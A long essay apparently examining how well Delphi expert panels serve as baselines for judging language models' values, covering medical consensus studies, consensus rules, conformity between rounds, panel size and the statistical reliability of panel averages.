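| 50 | 67% | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 87% |

With three options, GPT-5 does about as well as a panel member. With five, it does worse, but the gap is no larger where the experts were divided than where they agreed. The coefficients have wide margins of error, but they show no sign that GPT-5 departed from the panel on contested questions more than a panel member would.

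When a model departs from the panel on a question that divides experts, it may be making a mistake rather than taking a position. On 40 of the questions, no more than two of the four models chose the panel's most popular answer. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer specialist, judged that the models had reasoned poorly or lacked knowledge on 18 of these, had chosen a defensible alternative on 14, and had offered a useful insight on 8. In seven of the scenarios, no model mentioned NATALEE, an important trial of a drug given after surgery, although one model applied its results correctly elsewhere. Treatments with new or patchy evidence tend both to divide experts and to cause models to make mistakes.

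He was the only reviewer and knew how the panel had voted, so another specialist might sort the 40 differently. All four models chose the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions, so there was also no single model view to compare with the panel's.

Prior exposure is less of a concern here than in the spine study, because the detailed votes appeared only after the models had answered. The models could search the web, but Oseledchyk and colleagues checked the searches and references in all 324 answers and found no mention of the 2025 conference. However, some answers cited guidelines issued after the cut-off date in the prompt, and the check relied on the models' own records of their searches.

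### Obesity drugs, with nothing contested

Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, asked 11 models to agree or disagree with 31 statements about using obesity drugs alongside weight-loss surgery. The paper calls the expert panel a Delphi in a table heading but doesn't describe its rounds. The experts had reached consensus on every statement, with at least 74% support for each. Because no statement was contested, the study can't show whether models depart from experts mainly where experts disagree.

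The high agreement reported by Kermansaravi and colleagues doesn't mean much, because a program that always answered "agree" would also have endorsed all 31 statements. Their 93% concordance appears to be the share of statements, 29 of 31, that kept their grade after they averaged the experts' support with the models'. They also report a kappa of 0.81 among the models, but the percentages they published imply about 0.06. Only about three of the models' 341 answers were "disagree", so there is almost no disagreement from which to calculate kappa.

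The experts disagreed on only one of the two statements whose grades changed. That statement, on combining the drugs with endoscopic treatment, had 74% support among the experts, and all 11 models endorsed it, which fits the bias towards endorsement. The other was that there was too little evidence to recommend routine drug treatment before surgery. Every expert accepted it, but two models did not, which was the largest split among the models.

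The consensus had been public since 2024, and Kermansaravi and colleagues didn't test whether the models had already been exposed to it. They had also served on the panel they were evaluating. They acknowledge both problems and accept that the models may have agreed with the experts only because both drew on the same publications.

### Back to the classroom

Three other studies come closer to moral questions, although none used a Delphi panel. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models with ten human annotators on how to act in everyday scenarios. When fewer than nine of the ten annotators agreed, even the strongest models matched the majority only in the low to mid 80 percent range. The paper interprets this as regular divergence from clear social norms. But if eight of ten people choose an action, a person picked at random from the ten matches the majority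 80% of the time, so those models were doing about as well as the annotators.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) supports Autenrieth more directly. In dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, models often agreed with most people in clear cases but diverged sharply from them over contested trade-offs. By contrast, *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* found that models agreed poorly with physicians who largely agreed with one another. On 44 cases about matters such as consent and confidentiality, the physicians had a kappa of 0.77 among themselves, while unmodified versions of ChatGPT, LLaMA and Gemini had kappas of 0.32, 0.14 and 0 with the physicians' consensus. Kappa can be low because a model favours one answer, so this isn't proof of a different ethical outlook, but it counts against the idea that models depart from experts only where experts disagree.

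Autenrieth also observed that GPT-5.1 was firm where the experts were divided. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, found something similar when they repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had forecast the role of AI in pathology. The experts failed to agree on 39 of 180 questions. The researchers asked Llama 3 each question five times at its least random setting, and it answered all 180 consistently. But a single pathologist would probably also be consistent if asked the same question five times.

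The medical results therefore give Autenrieth's claim only limited support. Models match a panel's favourite answer less often as the panel becomes more divided, but so do the panel's members. The bias towards endorsement can't explain Autenrieth's results, because GPT-5.1 couldn't approve of both scenarios in a pair. The St. Gallen votes and the models' answers are public, so researchers could check more exactly whether models fall further behind individual experts on contested breast cancer questions than on agreed ones.

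## What does the baseline say where experts disagree?

An item is contested if it fails a numerical rule for consensus, which can happen for different reasons. If the experts have split into two camps, a model that takes a firm position conflicts with one of them. If all the experts value the item but some value it more, the model conflicts with almost none of them. If every expert thinks the answer depends on the pupil, the model conflicts with all of them, whichever side it takes.

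### Camps, mild spread and "it depends"

Suppose 20 teachers rate how important it is for an AI tutor to comfort unhappy pupils, and ten answer 2 while ten answer 9. The median is 5.5, which nobody chose. A model that answers 5 or 6 is half a point from the median but at least three points from every teacher's rating. Average distance from the teachers' ratings doesn't identify a better answer, because it is 3.5 points for every answer from 2 to 9. Moving closer to one group's rating adds the same distance from the other's.

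Suppose instead that ten teachers answer 5 and ten answer 6, because they all think comfort is right for some pupils and wrong for others. The median is still 5.5, but the IQR is 1 instead of 7. The median matches these teachers' ratings but gives a tutor little guidance, because a single number can't express the rule they have in mind, such as comforting a pupil who has had a bad day and referring one who is often in distress. To learn that rule, the organisers would have to ask about each situation separately, or offer "it depends" as an answer and then ask what it depends on.

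An item can also be contested when the answers differ only slightly. If seven teachers answer 7, five answer 8 and eight answer 9, they all think comfort matters a good deal. The item is still contested under Autenrieth's rule, because only 65% chose 8 or 9.

Readers can tell these cases apart if a study publishes how many experts chose each point on the scale, which takes only nine numbers per item. Even then, experts who give identical ratings can disagree about the reasons. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, mention interviews with members of an earlier Delphi panel on mental health care, who often had different reasons for giving the same response. Two teachers might both rate honesty 9, one because pupils have a right to the truth and the other because honesty makes pupils trust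 the tutor. They would then disagree about a comforting lie that made pupils trust the tutor more than the truth would.

### The same ratings under two rules

Brookes and colleagues wanted to know which results of an operation researchers should always measure, and which facts surgeons should always discuss with patients. After the last round, they kept an item if at least 70% of a group rated it 7, 8 or 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1, 2 or 3. They used the same 9-point scale as Autenrieth, so both rules can be applied to the same ratings.

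| Ratings from 20 experts | Median | IQR | Top-two share | Autenrieth's rule | Brookes and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 2s, ten 9s | 5.5 | 7 | 50% | Fails | Fails |
| Ten 5s, ten 6s | 5.5 | 1 | 0% | Fails | Fails |
| Seven 7s, five 8s, eight 9s | 8 | 2 | 65% | Fails | Passes |
| Four 2s, sixteen 9s | 9 | 0 | 80% | Passes | Fails |

The last two rows get opposite verdicts. Autenrieth's rule requires such high ratings that it rejects an item everyone rated 7 or higher. But it doesn't account for how strongly a small minority objects. In the last row, the IQR is 0 even though a fifth of the panel thinks the item hardly matters. Brookes and colleagues' limit on low ratings rejects that item.

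A different consensus rule would probably have changed one of Autenrieth's results. The principle of acknowledging what pupils perceive through their senses had a median of 9, an IQR of 2 and a top-two share of 65%. These figures imply that at least 18 of the 23 experts rated it 7 or higher. Under Brookes and colleagues' rule, it would pass unless four or more of the remaining experts rated it 3 or lower. If it passed, Autenrieth could not have written that the panel agreed on none of the emotional principles.

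Delphi studies have no standard rule for consensus. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, cite reviews in which the required share of the panel ranged from 50% to 97%, with a median of 75%. The number of points on the rating scale can also affect how much consensus a study finds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, in which the nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale, with a 75% cut-off, produced the least.

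Even unanimity depends on how researchers count it. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle online. Between 24% and 57% of the groups reached full consensus, depending on the definition of consensus. One difficulty was that about a fifth of the participants never posted, so a researcher has to decide whether a silent member agrees.

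Shao also gave the participants' starting answers to groups of language-model agents and had the agents discuss the puzzle. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairer comparisons. So a researcher who simulates a Delphi panel with language models to save money might well lose the disagreements she needs to record.

### Do later rounds persuade experts or put pressure on them?

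Agreement usually rises between rounds. The later ratings are a better baseline if panellists have learned from one another, but if panellists have only moved towards the majority, the later ratings contain less information than the first ones because they no longer show what each expert thought independently.

In the best-known defence of Delphi, the 1999 review *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that compared the accuracy of Delphi and other groups. Compared with averaging the answers of people who had no contact with each other, Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

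Those counts favour Delphi, but they don't show that feedback was responsible. Panellists answer more than once, and a second attempt may help even without feedback. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright themselves warned that laboratory versions differ from the original method in important ways, which makes it hard to generalise about Delphi.

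*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) discusses experiments with a control group whose members answered repeatedly without seeing anyone else's answers. In these experiments, feedback either didn't help or made the judgements worse. But most such experiments showed panellists only a mean or median, without any arguments, so an expert's only reason to change her mind was that other people disagreed with her.

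Rowe and Wright (1996) tested this by comparing three kinds of Delphi round. Some forecasters simply answered again, some saw the group's averages, and some saw other members' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the other two groups, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, while the other groups' changes did not tend to make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright concluded that people change their forecasts more readily under pressure to conform than in response to information, but that the changes prompted by information are better.

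Other work supports this. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a 1974 experiment in which a Delphi group that received reasons and statistics was more accurate than one that received statistics alone. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared giving experts in a real panel only reasons with giving them both reasons and statistics. According to Brookes and colleagues' summary, both groups changed their answers equally, but the reasons-only group ended up agreeing less. The experts who saw statistics seem to have used them to decide where to converge.

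Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter describes a 1971 study in which computing staff and naval personnel answered factual questions over several rounds. They became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. This is awkward for panels on values, because a computer scientist may be an expert on what an AI tutor can do but a beginner on what a distressed child needs.

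#### What happens when experts rate importance

All those experiments used questions with correct answers. Barrios and colleagues ran five Delphi studies on a question closer to values, asking 628 psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, social workers and occupational therapists which aspects of a patient's functioning were relevant to treating schizophrenia. Before the last round, each panellist saw what percentage of the panel had called each aspect relevant. Only 11.2% of the ratings then changed, about as few as in Autenrieth's last round.

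But where at least 75% of the panel had called an aspect relevant, the published averages imply that nearly half of the dissenting ratings switched to the majority side, while only about 4% of the majority's ratings switched away from it. That looks like strong conformity, but some of the switches may have corrected slips, because someone who ticks the wrong box on a nearly unanimous item usually lands in the minority. Barrios and colleagues had no control group without feedback, so they can't distinguish conformity from corrected slips.

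Where fewer than 75% of the panel had called an aspect relevant, support tended to fall further. Barrios and colleagues describe this as a shift against the group's opinion. That is true of aspects with between 50% and 75% support, but where fewer than half the panel supported an aspect, falling support is a move towards the majority. The instructions to keep the list as short as possible may explain the shift away from the majority, since a psychiatrist who learned that a third of her colleagues would drop an item had a reason to drop it too.

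Brookes and colleagues' trials are stronger evidence that feedback changes a baseline, because they assigned the type of feedback at random. In three studies of surgery, patients and health professionals rated up to 93 items, then re-rated those that passed a first cut (at most 51 in any study). Before the second round, half of them saw only their own group's ratings, and the rest saw the patients' and the professionals' ratings separately. Both halves changed about the same number of ratings, but they didn't always keep the same items. Depending on the study and on whether patients or professionals were rating, between 3% and 22% of items were kept under one kind of feedback but not the other.

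Some of those differences would have appeared even if everyone had seen the same feedback, since the smallest groups had only about 35 members. But in all three studies, patients and professionals agreed on more items when they saw each other's ratings. The share of items they agreed on rose from 65% to 74% for bowel cancer, from 82% to 94% for breast reconstruction and from 65% to 78% for oesophageal cancer.

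It is hard to tell why people changed their ratings, as two items from the bowel cancer study illustrate. At first, patients rated passing blood as more important than professionals did. Of the patients then shown only other patients' ratings, 79% called it essential, compared with 55% of those also shown the professionals' lower ratings. The second group may have deferred to the professionals or inferred that the symptom was less serious than they had feared. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed as more important than patients did, yet patients who saw those higher ratings were less likely to call it essential than patients who didn't (56% against 74%).

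*"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (Fish, MacLennan and colleagues, 2020) covers three Delphi surveys on cancer treatment that invited patients and professionals to explain why they had changed a score. The researchers could classify 2,068 of the answers. The most common reason, at 23%, was having had time to reflect. Another 21% involved seeing the question from someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those answers mentioned other participants' scores. So participants openly attributed roughly one change in seven to other participants' scores. The true share could be higher, since many participants gave no reason, and people who conform don't always notice or admit it.

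Many of the professionals who mentioned scores cited the patients' scores. If a surgeon learns that patients care more about incontinence than she had thought, that should affect her rating. So on questions of value, an expert who changes her mind after seeing other people's scores isn't necessarily conforming. It depends on whose scores they are and whether those people know something she doesn't. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who run such panels, notes that a single pooled summary hides differences between groups. A panellist who sees only that summary can't tell how each group scored, so she can't make this judgement.

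#### Anonymity and written reasons

Defenders of Delphi reply that anonymous, private answers already reduce the pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright also recommend collecting anonymous reasons from every panellist, including those near the median, because people may give the same answer for different reasons. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, suggest ways to make panellists evaluate one another's reasoning more thoroughly.

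Anonymity helps with status and embarrassment because it hides who said what, but panellists can still see the majority view in the summary. Rowe and Wright concede that statistical feedback may encourage the group pressure that Delphi was designed to prevent. More opinions don't necessarily help either. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reports a forecasting experiment in which group size affected how likely people were to change their minds, but not how much they changed them for the better.

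Some apparent convergence occurs without panellists changing their minds. Brookes and colleagues cite earlier research which found that panellists with minority opinions are more likely to drop out. Rowe and Wright call it a mistake to run more rounds "in the hope of forcing consensus" when panellists have basic reasons for their different answers.

Nobody can check whether a panel's ratings on values moved in the right direction after feedback, so it is safest to publish the ratings from before and after and compare the model with both. If the result holds for both sets, conformity between rounds can't explain it.

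Autenrieth's study is less exposed to this problem than most because 29 of his principles reached consensus before the experts saw any controlled feedback, although ten people had already discussed the subject at the workshop. Controlled feedback could have produced consensus only on the two principles that passed in the third round. But this also makes most of his baseline an ordinary expert survey, without the exchange of reasons that is supposed to make a Delphi panel better than a survey.

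### Scoring a model on contested items

The simplest approach is to score the model only on items that reached consensus. Each of these has a clear target, and a model that contradicts a nearly unanimous panel probably deserves a closer look. But this approach would discard 17 of Autenrieth's 48 principles and, from the spine surgeons' panel, 68 of the 166 items with published percentages. Those are the items on which a school or hospital most needs to know what the model does. The choice of consensus criterion also affects which items the model is tested on.

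#### Comparing whole distributions

A researcher can keep the contested items by comparing all the experts' answers with all the model's answers. On comfort and referral, 6% of Autenrieth's experts chose comfort, 47% chose referral and 47% chose both. To measure how far the model's percentages are from the experts', the researcher can add up the absolute differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the percentages are identical and 1 if the experts and the model have no answers in common.

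A model that always chose referral would be 0.53 from the panel, and so would one that always chose both. A model that always chose comfort would be 0.94 away. These distances are more informative than the label "contested", which doesn't distinguish between the three models.

To get a perfect score, the model would have to choose comfort in 6% of runs, referral in 47% and both in the rest, but no expert recommended that a tutor decide at random whether to comfort a child. Each of the eight experts who chose referral holds one view consistently and is also a distance of 0.53 from the panel.

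A researcher could avoid this by prompting the model to estimate how many experts would choose each answer. That would test whether the model can identify where experts disagree, which is useful if it will be describing that disagreement to a teacher. The test wouldn't show which answer the model itself tends to give.

#### Comparing the model with individual experts

The human ceiling is another way to include contested items. It tests whether the model disagrees with the experts more than they disagree with one another, which only works if the model and the experts are compared in the same way. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares them differently. In that study, 16 experts and a language model scored the same material. The average Spearman correlation across all 120 pairs of experts was only 0.158, while the model's correlation with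 the experts' average score was 0.715. The paper concludes that the model follows the experts' shared opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another.

An average is easier to match than a person because individual quirks cancel out. If 16 experts correlate at 0.158 with one another, a standard formula predicts that each will correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. Averaging therefore explains a good part of the gap between 0.158 and the model's 0.715. The model's correlation is still well above 0.34, which suggests that it was closer to the shared opinion than a typical expert was. However, nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation for any correlation to measure.

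*What Users Cannot See* (2026) handles the same problem more carefully. Two experts judged how well AI replies supported people emotionally. They agreed with each other on whether a reply endorsed the user's view at a kappa of only 0.40, while two language models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

In the earlier example with five experts, the model's order (honesty, care, autonomy, fairness) has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with the experts' pooled order. Its correlations with the individual experts are 0.8, 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.48. The experts' correlations with one another average 0.44. So although the model's order seems close to the panel's, it is on average about as far from an individual expert's order as the experts' orders are from each other.

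The pooled ranking scores 0.72 against these five experts, which is the highest score any ranking could achieve. No ranking can fully agree with all five, because the second and third experts' rankings have a correlation of 0. Reporting the model's 0.48 beside the experts' 0.44 and the maximum of 0.72 gives a fairer picture than reporting 0.8 alone.

A low human ceiling is easy to reach, so a model can pass by being as inconsistent as a badly divided panel. The ceiling also depends on how agreement is calculated. For *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in crisis, three human raters made 2,908 yes-or-no judgements about models' replies. Their kappa was 0.640 when the researchers pooled all the judgements, but 0.434 when they calculated it for each aspect of the replies and averaged the results. A model with a kappa of 0.55 would be below the first ceiling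 but above the second. The paper attributes most of the drop to aspects on which nearly all the answers were the same, rather than to real confusion among the raters.

### What should a model do on a contested question?

These scores don't determine how a model should behave when experts disagree. One option is to stay neutral, which three of Autenrieth's 17 experts preferred when he asked whether an AI system should pass on values to pupils. Autenrieth argues that neutrality is impossible, because every answer to a frustrated pupil either offers emotional support or doesn't.

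His objection is convincing about actions but less so about opinions. A tutor can decline to tell a pupil which party to vote for and still be helpful. Neutrality is therefore possible on some contested questions but not others, and asking a panel about "values" in general can't show which questions the experts would put in each group.

A model could instead present several views and let the user choose. The nine experts who thought both neutrality and active teaching of values important may have had something like this in mind, although Autenrieth's question didn't offer it as an answer. This approach suits a teacher who is planning a lesson and wants to know what specialists think, but it is much less suitable for the unhappy pupil, who needs a response rather than a summary of the literature. The model must also decide which views to include. Including too many creates false balance, and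 leaving some out is a less visible way of taking a side.

Autenrieth comes closest to a third view, that a model may take one reasonable position as long as people know what it is. An advantage of this view is that it matches how human teachers work. Schools let their staff have a philosophy of education, and parents can usually find out what it is.

The main objection is scale. A teacher who believes in personally comforting pupils affects one class, and next year's teacher may believe something else. A popular AI tutor would treat millions of pupils the same way, so a view that is harmless as one among many could displace the others. Openness about the tutor's values helps a school choose a product, but a nine-year-old is unlikely to read about those values or recognise their influence. Autenrieth recognises part of this problem. He says that concern about a model's influence should depend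 on whether users can recognise it and respond, and he thinks it is important to find out whether a model's positions can be changed, which would let schools choose different ones.

He doesn't say how much expert support makes a position reasonable. A panel could help if the organisers asked each expert which answers she would accept, as well as which one she prefers. Autenrieth's question about comfort and referral came close to this by allowing "both" as an answer. The replies suggest that nearly all the experts would accept referral, but only nine of the 17 would accept comfort from the tutor itself.

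## How many experts does a baseline need?

Autenrieth asked 17 people his question about comfort and referral, and 23 people rated his 48 principles. He collected 102,960 answers from GPT-5.1. The large number of model answers reduces noise only on the model's side, so the whole comparison is less precise than it looks.

Most of the random error in comparing the model with a small expert panel comes from the panel. Each of the 144 scenarios appeared in 1,430 of the model's choices, so random variation between runs gives a scenario's win rate a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the figure that unlimited data would give. If 17 of 23 randomly chosen experts rate a principle 8 or 9, the standard error of that share is 9.2 points. The difference between two such percentages would have a standard error of 9.3 points,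 because the squares of the two errors add up. Even unlimited runs of the model would reduce this only to 9.2 points.

Asking GPT-5.1 the same question repeatedly shows how consistent its answers are, but not what a 24th expert would have said.

### One vote in 23

Under the 70% part of Autenrieth's consensus criterion, a principle needs 17 of 23 votes, because 16 is only 69.6%. One panellist's choice between a 7 and an 8 can therefore determine whether a principle is classified as contested.

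Autenrieth doesn't give margins of error for these shares, but readers can calculate them from his counts. Using the Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small groups, the 95% range is about 54% to 87% for 17 votes out of 23, and 49% to 84% for 16 votes. The ranges mostly overlap, yet a principle with 17 votes passes the 70% threshold and one with 16 fails. A principle would need 21 votes for its whole range to lie above 70%.

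One of the 17 experts wanted the tutor itself to comfort the pupil. The same method gives a range of about 1% to 27% for the share of similar experts who would agree, so this was probably a minority view, though the minority could be sizeable.

A principle can also end up on the contested list by chance. Suppose 75% of all suitable experts would rate it 8 or 9. A random panel of 23 would give it the necessary 17 ratings of 8 or 9 only about 65% of the time. With 272 experts, it would pass about 97% of the time. Some of Autenrieth's 19 contested principles may have failed for this reason, which further weakens his claim that the model diverges "precisely" where experts disagree.

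All these calculations assume random sampling, but Delphi organisers deliberately choose people for their knowledge and experience (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005, *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*). If the choice favours one school of thought, every percentage may be wrong in the same direction, and the intervals don't allow for that. Feedback is also a problem, because people who have seen one another's answers no longer answer independently. The intervals are best read as the uncertainty that would remain even if the organisers had chosen the panel without bias.

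### How reliable is the panel's average?

A value ordering usually depends on averages across the panel, which can be steadier than the verdict on a single item. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how steady:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between two experts' ratings. R is the reliability of the panel's average ratings, which is their expected correlation with the average ratings of a second panel of the same size, made up of the same kind of people. If r is only 0.1, the average of 23 experts has a reliability of 2.3 / 3.2, or about 0.72.

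The panel's reliability also limits the correlation a model can be expected to reach. If a model's ordering matched the average of all such experts perfectly and was measured without error, its expected correlation with this panel would be the square root of R, or about 0.85, because the panel's average differs slightly from the average of all such experts. The model could score higher by luck, but treating 1.0 as the attainable maximum would underrate it. By the same reasoning, a model that correlates at 0.6 with the panel would probably correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all such experts.

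The table gives calculated values for other panels.

| Experts | Reliability if r = 0.1 | Highest expected correlation | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 17 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 272 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To reach a reliability of 0.9, a panel needs 81 experts if their ratings correlate at 0.1, but only 21 if they correlate at 0.3. So 23 experts may be enough for one subject and far too few for another. Autenrieth doesn't report how well his experts' ratings correlated. The correlation could easily be low, since most of the ratings were near the top of the scale and left little variation for the experts to share.

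In the study of managerial decisions, the average correlation between the 16 experts was 0.158. The formula gives their average score a reliability of 0.75 and a highest expected correlation of 0.87. The model's correlation of 0.715 was therefore closer to the attainable maximum than it looks, although those scores also had a ceiling effect.

### Resampling the panel

Reliability describes the ordering as a whole. To find out which individual ranks are secure, researchers can resample the panel, a technique called the bootstrap. A computer draws 23 names from the 23 panellists, putting each one back after drawing it, so some experts appear more than once and others not at all. It works out the new panel's ordering and repeats the process at least a thousand times. If honesty comes first in nearly every resample, its rank doesn't depend on one or two people.

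The five experts who ranked honesty, autonomy, care and fairness provide a small example. Their final rankings can form 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough to count exactly. Autonomy beats care in 97% of them, and honesty beats autonomy in 78%. Care beats fairness in only 57%, while fairness beats care in 32% and the two tie in the rest. A model that put fairness above care would therefore have departed from the panel's published order, but not from anything the panel had settled. (Five experts are too few for a real analysis. Akins and colleagues warn that the bootstrap may be inaccurate with fewer than 20.)

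Resampling can only draw on opinions the panel already contains. If nobody on a panel thinks tutors should never discuss feelings, no resample will include that opinion.

Later guides cite a study by Akins and colleagues when they discuss small panels. The researchers wanted at least 15 answers and expected about 70% of people to reply, so they recruited 23 specialists in patient safety, all of whom replied. The specialists rated 54 items from 1 to 4. The researchers then compared the panel's results with those from 1,000 and 2,000 resamples of its answers, and concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable answers. The study's main weakness is that the average over many resamples will be close to the original average whatever the size of the panel, because the resamples are all drawn from the same 23 people's answers.

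Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* by starting with large panels. They took the first-round ratings from three medical Delphi surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. For each panel size from 20 to 500, they drew 1,000 random panels and counted how many items had exactly the same median as in the full survey. On average, panels of 20 reproduced 67% of the medians, panels of 40 reproduced 76%, panels of 60 reproduced 81% and panels of 200 reproduced 90%.

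Manyara and colleagues regard 80% as high, so they recommend 60 to 80 participants. For a single group, such as clinicians, they suggest that 20 to 30 may be enough, since random panels of that size reproduced between 64% and 77% of that group's medians. That may be adequate for listing what a medical trial should report, but it is a weak basis for ranking values. When most values have a median of 9, a value whose median falls to 8 moves from a tie for first place to near the bottom.

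In this test, panel size had almost no effect on the share of items that reached consensus, which was 69% for panels of 20 and 68% for panels of 500. But the share varied more among small panels. The middle half of results spanned 15 percentage points for panels of 20 and about 5 for panels of 300 or more, so the result from any one small panel was a less reliable estimate of consensus.

### What do the guides recommend, and do second panels agree?

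Most guides recommend smaller panels than Manyara and colleagues do. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* favours 8 to 23 experts, but warns that each member of a ten-person panel supplies a tenth of the result. *From Opinions to Outcomes* suggests 10 to 15 if the panellists have similar backgrounds and up to 20 if they don't. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* suggests 10 to 30 for similar experts and at least 30 for mixed panels, sometimes as many as 60 to 90.

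Advice on panel size varies partly because panels serve different purposes. *Developing a consensus-based motivational care pathway for individuals with lower limb fractures*, a plan for a Delphi study, cites the view that adding experts beyond 25 to 30 produces no new ideas. That may well be true, but measuring how many experts hold each opinion takes more people than collecting every opinion.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* also says that the usual calculations of statistical power don't apply to a Delphi panel, because it isn't a sample drawn to detect an effect. This makes sense for a panel that is writing a curriculum, but less sense for one used as a baseline, where a difference between the model and the experts is an effect. A study with a small panel can miss a real difference or find one that isn't there.

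The most direct check on a panel's results is to give the same questions to a second panel. *Criteria required for an acceptable point-of-care test for UTI detection*, a Delphi study on tests for urinary infections, states that all Delphi studies lack reproducibility because the results depend on the panel. It used only one panel, so it did not test this claim. Dalkey and Rourke's two groups gave similar ratings, but both were students from the same campus.

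*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) discusses a clearer case, in which two panels of security experts answered the same questions. They estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. The panels' estimates were 16.6 percentage points apart on average, and one panel was consistently lower. Both gave higher estimates for more capable AI, so they agreed better on the order than on the numbers. That is mildly encouraging for baselines that use only the order. But this order was almost built into the question, since a more capable assistant should hardly make an attacker less likely to succeed, whereas a panel asked whether curiosity matters more than patience has no such obvious order to follow.

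### Experts who leave

Panels also shrink between rounds. Autenrieth lost six of his 23 experts (26%) between the second and third rounds. That is normal, since Manyara and colleagues report losses of 11% to 33% in recent Delphi surveys on how to report research. The leg fracture study allowed for a loss of 25% between rounds. At that rate, a panel of 23 would have about 17 members in its second round and 13 in its third. To have 23 in the third round, organisers would have to start with 41.

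A smaller panel has wider margins of error, but drop-out can do more harm because it can look like growing agreement. Suppose 16 of 23 experts rate comfort 8 or 9, one fewer than the 17 needed to reach the 70% threshold. If six of the other seven then leave, support rises to 16 out of 17 (94%), although nobody has changed their mind. Support can also cross the threshold when equal numbers leave from each side. If 15 of 23 experts support an item (65%) and three supporters and three opponents leave, support becomes 12 out of 17 (71%). Organisers can't assume the losses are random, given the earlier finding that panellists with minority opinions leave more often.

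Six experts left Autenrieth's study and 17 stayed. Recalculating the second round for only those 17 would show how much of the change in the two principles that passed late came from the departures. Researchers can also compare the first answers of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed. If the two groups differed, the final ratings describe only the experts who were willing to continue.

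The list of items can shrink too. *Development of an evidence-based pressure injury prevention care bundle for home-care settings* reports that Kendall's W rose from 0.321 to 0.388 and interprets the rise as modest convergence. But between the two figures, the panel fell from 21 experts to 20 and the list from 31 items to 28. Dropping an item that splits the panel can raise W even if every remaining rating stays the same.

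### What 272 experts could and couldn't settle

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, had 272 experts, nearly 12 times as many as Autenrieth's. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. If 70% of a random sample chose an answer, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points with 34 people and 7 with 163.

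On one question, every expert could pick the three most worrying risks from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average. The percentages are consistent with 213 respondents, so the top figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. With 23 experts, the margin would be about 17 points.

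The large panel therefore measured the lack of agreement quite precisely. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left the most popular choice out of their top three, and a thousand more experts would probably only confirm this. Adding experts reduces the error in a panel's average but doesn't bring their opinions closer together.

The study also didn't settle the order of the most severe risks. Their average scores on a five-point scale were 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities an average 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. For power centralisation, the average was 18.0% and the interval 12.1% to 24.8%. If a model ranked these two risks the other way round, we couldn't conclude from these figures that it disagreed with the experts. A baseline can distinguish two values only if the gap between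 them is large compared with the error, and some gaps are too small for any affordable panel to detect.

Experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. When the panel's median rating for a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", the ratings met the consensus criterion 81% of the time, compared with 14% when the median was "moderately vulnerable". The paper concludes that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable and disagree about the middling cases. But part of this pattern is arithmetic. The criterion required more than 60% of the ratings to equal the median, and at least half must equal it when it is at the top of the scale, but not when it is in the middle.

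The paper also separates two sources of disagreement. Better evidence could in principle settle disagreements about who is exposed to a risk. Disagreements about who should be responsible are mostly about values, such as how much blame a company deserves if it only supplied the computers, so neither more data nor more experts would resolve them.

### Can simulated experts fill the gap?

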